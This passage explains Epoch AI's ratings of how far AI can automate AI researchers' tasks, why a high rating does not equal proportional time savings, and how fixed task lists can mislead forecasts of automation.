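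Epoch AI rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI completes most of the task, but a person still supervises, corrects and approves the work. The time saved depends on how long that supervision takes, so an average rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean that AI saves 80% of the time. If supervision takes half as long as the task used to, AI saves only 50%.

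The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and the list doesn't include working hours, success rates or checking times. To complete the assessment, someone would have to ask AI researchers to record their time for a few weeks, and would also have to collect recent examples of each task and test AI on them, much as Epoch AI did with its own staff's work.

A list of the tasks people do now can also become outdated before AI can do all of them. For example, researchers write memos to tell their colleagues what an experiment found. AI agents may be able to share those results another way, which would make the memos unnecessary even if AI still wrote them badly. Anyone who assumed that automation required AI to master every task on the list would then predict it too late.
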